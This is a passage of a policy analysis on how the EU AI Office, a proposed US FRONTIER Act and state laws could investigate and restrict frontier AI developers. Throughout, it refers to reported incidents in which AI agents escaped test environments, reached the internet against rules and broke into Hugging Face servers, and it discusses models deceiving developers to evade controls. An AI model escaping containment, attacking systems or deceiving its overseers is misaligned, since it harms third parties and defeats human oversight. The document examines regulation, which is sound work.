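| Fine for a breach (Article 101) | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the company to reply | The same |

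The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1 per cent for withholding information, but the current text of Article 101 sets the same cap for every offence. Hiding a damaging test log therefore doesn't reduce a developer's maximum fine, though it may reduce the chance of being fined at all.

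Negligence is enough for a fine, and it is much easier to prove than the culpability needed to remove an American bank manager. A company could well be negligent if its leaders did not understand what their own agents were doing.

### Thirty-one votes for a warning

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appoints for two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members, at least 31, to vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the matter.

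The panel can also ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information. The member in charge of the task needs the backing of only a third of the panel (20 members) to do this, but the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

Oddly, an alert takes more votes than a request for a company's documents. The Commission's reason is that an alert could have serious implications for the provider. But an alert is not binding, and the AI Office could keep it confidential while it checks the facts. The usual argument for letting a minority open an inquiry is especially strong here, because a mistaken alert would take up two weeks of the office's time, while failing to issue a necessary one could do great harm. Twenty votes would have been a better threshold for both alerts and document requests.

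The damage is limited because the Commission can request information without waiting for the panel, for example after a press report. It has also opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on another company's model have a legal right to complain about that model's provider. But no complainant or whistleblower can force the Commission to open an inquiry, whereas in Germany a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a parliamentary one.

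### Access to the model

Until August, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

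Article 92 now lets the Commission require access to a model, including its source code. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself), the machines it runs on, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer might learn from the logs how to prepare its next model for the tests.

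The Commission may hire outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with the developer or another provider in at least the previous twelve months.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and question people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. But the articles on the models themselves do not mention inspections. The Commission can fine a developer for falsely saying that a test log does not exist, but it would first have to discover the lie.

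### Taking a model off the market

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out.

The Commission can use the second kind only if it has evaluated the model and the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal has no such test, so the article, read literally, lets the Commission take a model off the market on weaker grounds than it needs to demand an extra safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a safeguard is the milder step. The first kind covers Articles 53 and 54 but not the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission cannot use it to tell a developer to meet those duties, and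 has to go through an evaluation instead.

Developers can also negotiate. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the promise binding and close the matter.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission may order a company to keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on a first look, an infringement. The test resembles the one the Dutch Enterprise Chamber applied to Nexperia's chief executive, and neither the rules nor the Dutch law sets a time limit. A company would normally have at least ten working days to comment first. In an emergency the Commission can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly.

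A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention them, and the AI Act required the Commission only to work out the details of the procedure, which arguably does not include adding a new restriction. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the rules only set out how to do so quickly. Like any market ban, an interim order would not stop a company from running the model on its own computers.

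### What the accused company can see and say

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The draft rules allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The final rules do not provide for an oral hearing.

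The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts may read nearly everything else without redactions, but they may not tell their client what it contains. This is reasonable when the file includes a rival developer's test results, but it also means the company engineers best able to spot a mistake in the evidence may never see it.

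A company can challenge any decision in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them. Judges usually defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments and look mainly for obvious errors, which would help the Commission in a dispute about how dangerous a model is. The decision stays in force during an appeal unless a judge agrees to suspend it.

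The European Commission can fine a company itself, and a company that wants to contest the fine has to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has to persuade a court before it can collect a penalty. The European Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

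### The record since August 2026

The AI Office almost certainly made its first information requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. More than 30 other companies, which had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks, received questions about this and about copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had skipped some developers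 because it was already in close contact with them. A request therefore did not mean that the Commission suspected the recipient of anything serious.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is investigating an AI system. Article 91 does not give model providers that option, so a provider that ignored a letter because of its title could be fined.

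The questions about escaped agents came later. Officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (17 October 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen had called a meeting of the scientific panel about the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she told its members that agents had also got out of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and some of the organisations that evaluate models.

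The Commission sent the second set of questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had occurred and which models had behaved in this way. It received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

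Several newspapers had been calling this an investigation since October. That is fair in ordinary speech, but a request for information is legally very different from proceedings. In a request, the Commission asks a company to explain itself, and it may take no further action. Proceedings are a step towards a fine. If the Commission opens them and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them with a formal decision, though it can reopen the case later if the company misled it or the risks change. A company that is listed or about to sell shares to the public would also have to tell its investors about proceedings. On 4 December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced any proceedings.

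### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. Article 2(8) separately excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), adds that the duties apply once the company markets the model.

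Several lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to the agents' escapes in the summer, because they happened during tests. The exclusion for testing fits OpenAI's internal prototype especially well, since the company never meant to release it.

A Commission official took the opposing view, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

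The lawyers have the better argument on the wording of the definition. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it to others, and it is not doing that when an agent breaks into somebody's server. The Commission's view is also awkward because the rules would begin to apply only when an agent escapes, so the AI Office could not check a developer's containment until it had failed.

Article 55 gives the Commission stronger arguments. It requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources appear to have this in mind when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so they are providers with duties under Article 55. But they can reply that those duties concern the models they sell and that a prototype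 is a different model.

Whether a prototype falls under the exclusion for models not yet on the market may depend on how the developer made it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large training run as the same model, from the start of that run. A prototype that shares its training run with a released model would then be covered by the rules before anyone sold it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they explain why the Commission wanted to know which models were involved. The exclusion is also of little help to a developer that was testing a model already on sale.

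Article 2(8) also makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. This means planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to test inside a laboratory, so the exception gives the Commission little help.

The dates could also make it harder to fine the companies. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies can argue that they cannot be fined for conduct in July. The Commission would probably have to base a fine on conduct that continued into August or happened later, such as never correcting a risk assessment, reporting an incident late or giving a misleading answer to one of the Commission's questions.

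If the companies win on the testing exclusion, the EU will have no power under the AI Act over the stage at which both incidents occurred, and only new legislation could change that.

### How long would a fine take?

The nearest precedent is the Commission's case against X, formerly Twitter, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission enforces that law directly against the largest platforms, much as it enforces the AI Act against model providers.

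| Step in the X case | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 | – |
| Opening of proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 67 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 207 |
| Fine of €120 million | 5 December 2025 | 511 |

The Commission took 718 days, almost two years, to fine X after opening proceedings against it. At that pace, a case opened around the start of 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. The company could then challenge the fine in court, as X did.

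An AI case may take longer than two years. The fine on X covered the violations that were easiest to prove: a misleading blue tick, an inadequate database of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The Commission had still not decided whether X had done enough about illegal content and manipulation. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would raise a similarly hard question, whether the company had assessed its risks properly, and it would be the first case under a new law. But the basic facts are less contested than usual, because OpenAI has published its own technical report.

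The Commission can close a case faster when the company agrees to its demands. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users to watch videos, and threatened to suspend the reward scheme. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back. The case closed 105 days after it opened. Article 93 allows a similar agreement over a systemic risk. A promise to isolate test machines and admit outside inspectors would probably do more for safety than a fine in 2028 for a model no longer in use.

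Politics may slow or soften the case. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, his administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Officials deciding on a fine for OpenAI will have this in mind, although the Commission did open another case against X in January 2026, over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

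### Italy and ChatGPT: four weeks for a restriction, 19 months for a fine

Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 how quickly a regulator can act against an AI developer under an older law. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that a fault had exposed some users' payment details and chat titles, that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and that the company did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone, under an urgency rule that required his colleagues to confirm it afterwards.

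OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the authority listed the changes it required. OpenAI published clearer information about its use of data, gave people a way to object to it and asked users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

The Italian authority took far longer to impose a sanction. It decided on a €15 million fine in November 2024 and announced it that December, along with an order for OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed and said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

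The temporary restriction achieved more than the final penalty. It required one signature and no finding of guilt, and it changed how OpenAI treated its users. This is a good argument for the Commission's new power to order interim measures. But the court gave its judgment almost three years after the order. A regulator with this power can get most of what it wants before any judge has looked at the evidence, and a company with less money than OpenAI might not survive until the judgment.

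The Italian order worked because ChatGPT was a public service that OpenAI wanted to keep selling. An order to keep a model off the market gives a developer much less reason to change how it tests a prototype.

### Forty people

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission had since added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 work on safety, the safety staff would total 78. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

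For comparison, the Federal Reserve's teams at the eight most important American banking companies had a total of 120 to 160 people in 2014. The AI Office's staff have to read more than 30 companies' answers about copyright, assess the most advanced models and prepare two cases against companies with excellent lawyers. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July also made the office responsible for AI systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI inside the largest online platforms.

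Forty people are probably enough to send information requests and read the replies, but unlikely to be enough to evaluate several frontier models a year, with new versions arriving every few months. The staff shortage will affect evaluations first, because the Commission has to supply the testers, whereas a company can answer requests with its own staff.

Outside experts could fill part of the gap. In November the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay and what they may publish. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers, a tie the Commission must weigh before it appoints them.

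## US laws and bills on frontier developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill that would let the US commerce secretary order a developer to stop using an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act may not cover models at that stage. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would also require developers to report serious incidents and the largest developers to allow inspections by private inspectors. Critics say it would let the government stop a model but wouldn't give it the means to determine whether it should.

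### Three sizes of developer

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register, and report on risks from internal use |
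| Very large | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a start-up that has raised billions but has no revenue would still have to report incidents. Perhaps five companies would fall in the top tier.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake, because developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computation. A dangerous model in 2029 might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the law.

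### Reports within 72 hours

A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning facts that give it reason to believe one has occurred. The term covers theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

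OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so under this rule the company would have had to report it by 23 July at the latest. However, the bill does not define "loss of control". If the term includes agents reaching the internet against the rules, which an internal team noticed in late May, the reporting deadline would have passed about six weeks before the break-in. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

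The bill requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so the report could be very short. Any further requirements depend on rules that the Under Secretary may or may not write.

### Licensed verifiers

Each very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body that the Under Secretary licenses after finding that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. It could request access to any staff, systems or unredacted records it reasonably needs, and a developer that refused would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

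The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, and the bill gives no method for doing so. A very useful model could pass even if most people would refuse to accept its risk.

If the verifier decides that a model fails this test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary does not have to act on the referral. The verifier may also report other violations to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have signed up to receive such reports.

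When a verifier recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to say what it intends to do, but no section expressly requires it to make the correction. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. One that follows a weak framework faces less risk of a fine, unless the Under Secretary sets strict minimum requirements for frameworks.

### How the secretary could stop a model

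Section 8 lets the secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

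- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this allows an order against a present risk of a disaster that may be years away. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the word "imminent" with almost no meaning.

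The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, so it fits the second item. Nobody was hurt, and nothing known about it suggests damage near $1 billion. The secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could do far more harm to a hospital network or a power company if they kept running.

| Step | What it takes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days |
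| Hearing | An application from the developer within 10 days | The secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving it |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons, made while the provisional order is in force | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding on the facts at that time | Up to 90 days each time |

The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The secretary can skip this step if there is no time, but must explain why in writing. Orders cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

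At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and let the developer see the information behind the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in the rules on suspending government contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less proof than a court requires in an ordinary lawsuit. The secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the developer would be appealing to the department that issued the order.

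Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer would apparently never get an ordinary review. An American bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend a temporary order, and there seems little reason to make an AI developer wait longer. A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

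The time limits are the best part of the design. The secretary would have to justify each extension with current facts and could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts. South Korea's constitution, by contrast, suspends an impeached official for as long as the trial takes. But the bill does not require the secretary to weigh the cost of an order. Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, while a complete suspension for 45 days would cost the developer about $2.5 billion in revenue. In a case like this, the secretary plainly should use the bill's option to restrict only the dangerous use.

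Defying an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 45 days could bring a penalty of up to $450 million. Anyone who wilfully defies an order could also be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. At a rich company, the threat of prison would probably deter executives more than the daily penalty would deter the company.

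### Can the government stop a model but not investigate it?

The bill gives neither the secretary nor the Under Secretary the power to issue subpoenas, question staff or enter a developer's offices. The criticism that it provides a sanction without an inquiry is correct to that extent, but overstated for the very large developers.

After a serious incident, the Under Secretary may order one of these developers to obtain an extra assessment, and the verifier has the access described above. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can then ask for the full assessment and its supporting material. A government lawyer could therefore obtain test logs without a subpoena, provided the verifier had collected them. But refusing to hand over this material is not one of the offences that carry a fine, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for an injunction.

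The other developers have no licensed verifier. A large developer pays an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own framework, and the government receives the audit report but has no right to the records behind it. A developer in the lowest tier has to submit only reports that it writes itself. The secretary can suspend any of these developers' models, but the government cannot require most of the developers to provide the evidence for a suspension.

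Section 8 could therefore fail if a secretary who knows little does nothing, or issues a provisional order on weak evidence, hoping the hearing will reveal more. A clause modelled on the banking rule about incomplete books would let the secretary restrict a model when its developer withheld the logs.

The simplest fix would be to let the Under Secretary demand documents after any reported incident, and to let developers appeal quickly to a judge. Developers would object to the burden, but the Federal Trade Commission can already make them produce documents on slight suspicion.

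### An Under Secretary without a budget

The bill creates the office of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. Within 180 days, the office would have to write rules on safety frameworks, on verifiers and on which changes to a model require a new report. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special pay for technical staff. The office could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

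The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, gave much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the Commerce Department. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre. Congress often funds offices through separate laws, so the lack of funding is easier to fix than the lack of expertise.

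The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making an emergency finding but can ignore the advice. Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from several agencies acting at once, but it leaves the decision to one political appointee whom the president can dismiss. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have begun to investigate whether the present secretary, Howard Lutnick, made decisions influenced by holdings in the chipmaker Nvidia associated with his family.

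Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any "member of the public", which would include employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But it does not stop a company from firing an employee for reporting, and the Under Secretary does not have to read the report.

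### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill. She published a summary of a new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

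Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, wants to pass it before January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It was introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, but it might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which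 began in a test of an unreleased model.

### Investigators that cannot punish

In US aviation, separate agencies investigate accidents and impose sanctions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and can subpoena documents and witnesses. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, which the transportation secretary must respond to within 90 days but can reject. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the NTSB, can fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

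The law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This keeps the investigation from becoming an early dispute over liability, and gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information. The rule covers only the board's own conclusions, so victims can still sue and use the underlying facts.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2024 investigation of Boeing showed how much the board can achieve without fines. In January, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight. In March, the board's chair told senators that Boeing had not named the workers responsible for that part of the aircraft, and the company soon supplied the names. In June, after Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to the evidence, which is about the closest it comes to a sanction.

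The Cyber Safety Review Board copied this model for computer security, but with much less authority. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order. It could not issue subpoenas and relied on companies to cooperate. In a 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had read American officials' email, the board nonetheless blamed Microsoft for a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft had publicly suggested how the hackers obtained a crucial key, and corrected that account only after the board kept asking.

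Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, so it had good reason to answer the board. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating their next case, the hacking of American telephone companies by a group known as Salt Typhoon. Abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress, though President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025.

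An AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would suit incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the evidence is in logs and several companies may be repeating the same mistake. The board would not learn of most such incidents on its own, because an escaped agent leaves no visible wreckage as a plane crash does. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report would bring them to the board's attention, and the board, being independent, could do the investigating that the bill leaves out. Developers might also be more candid with such a board. Under the bill, incident reports could go to state attorneys general who can sue, so company lawyers would word them carefully.

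### What the states have done

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier developers. SB 813, a California bill, would rely on private overseers. The table compares all three with the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Who gathers information | Who can act on it | Largest penalty | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The Office of Emergency Services, from incident reports due within 15 days | The state attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
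| RAISE Act, New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, from reports due within 72 hours | The state attorney general, in court | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| SB 813, California, in its 2025 version | Licensed private overseers | The overseer, by withdrawing its certificate | Loss of a legal defence | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary, from reports due within 72 hours, and licensed verifiers | US and participating state attorneys general, in court; the commerce secretary, by emergency order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order | Proposal |

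The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would collect complaints about them from the public. Illinois passed its own frontier-safety law, SB 315, shortly before the June draft in Congress.

A state attorney general needs little evidence to open an investigation. California's can issue subpoenas under a general power to investigate, and New York's can issue them over repeated fraud or illegality in business. The states are therefore better equipped to investigate than the federal Under Secretary would be. To win a penalty, either attorney general would have to prove a violation in court.

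California's SB 53 has a narrower duty to report incidents than the federal FRONTIER Act. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not have. OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control under SB 53, because nobody was hurt.

Enforcement of SB 53 has consisted mostly of accusations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. New York's law has not yet taken effect.

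### What the federal bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reports, outside audits and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the bill also forbids states to enforce such duties, which suggests that the sponsors meant to include them.

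Under the bill, general consumer law would still apply, so the lawsuit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protection might also remain in force, since it falls outside the three areas. Participating state attorneys general could sue over the new federal duties, but the bill does not specify whether they could use their own subpoena powers to prepare a case.

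Supporters of federal preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but has little force for the FRONTIER Act, because the act's heavier duties fall on companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI.

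At the same debate Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked a three-year ban on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft limited the ban to three years, but the bill as introduced sets no end date. The bill also does not make the ban depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech, the states might still be unable to restore their own reporting requirements.

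Trahan's new version would set a floor and keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is a better arrangement while nobody knows which rules work, but somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, New York's penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, while the federal penalty is $1 million a day and would exceed New York's by the fourth day.

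### Private overseers that developers choose

SB 813 grew out of an idea that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield called "regulatory markets" in 2019. Under this model, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private overseers to achieve them. Each developer chooses an overseer and follows its rules, and the government withdraws the licence of any overseer that performs badly. In the 2025 version of SB 813, joining was voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence if sued over injury or damage caused by its AI.

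Private overseers could pay AI specialists the salaries they expect and change tests in weeks, while a public agency may need a year to amend a rule. Competition among overseers might also produce cheaper and better tests.

Competition could just as easily produce lenient overseers, because the developer chooses and pays its overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave their highest grade to securities that later collapsed. A reckless developer can also stay out of a voluntary scheme, while a developer that joins gets legal protection even if its overseer was careless.

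The FRONTIER Act would remove some of these problems, because the largest developers could not opt out and certification would not shield them from lawsuits. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the fault. But there would be only about five clients, so a verifier that lost one by being strict would lose about a fifth of the market. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers, and paying the verifiers from a common levy, would remove this pressure to be lenient.

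The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But immunity for ordinary carelessness is too generous. A cap on damages with compulsory insurance would give verifiers more reason to be thorough.

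## Checks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have accepted voluntarily

OpenAI's founders chose to give a non-profit board control of the business so that its directors could put safety ahead of profit. Any board can dismiss a chief executive, but most boards answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had an agreement to return, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

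### A dismissal without an inquiry

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had given the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He later testified that most of the screenshots in it came from one executive, Mira Murati. He had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The directors hired nobody to check the claims and did not ask Altman to answer them. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, without giving an example.

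Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Over the weekend the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

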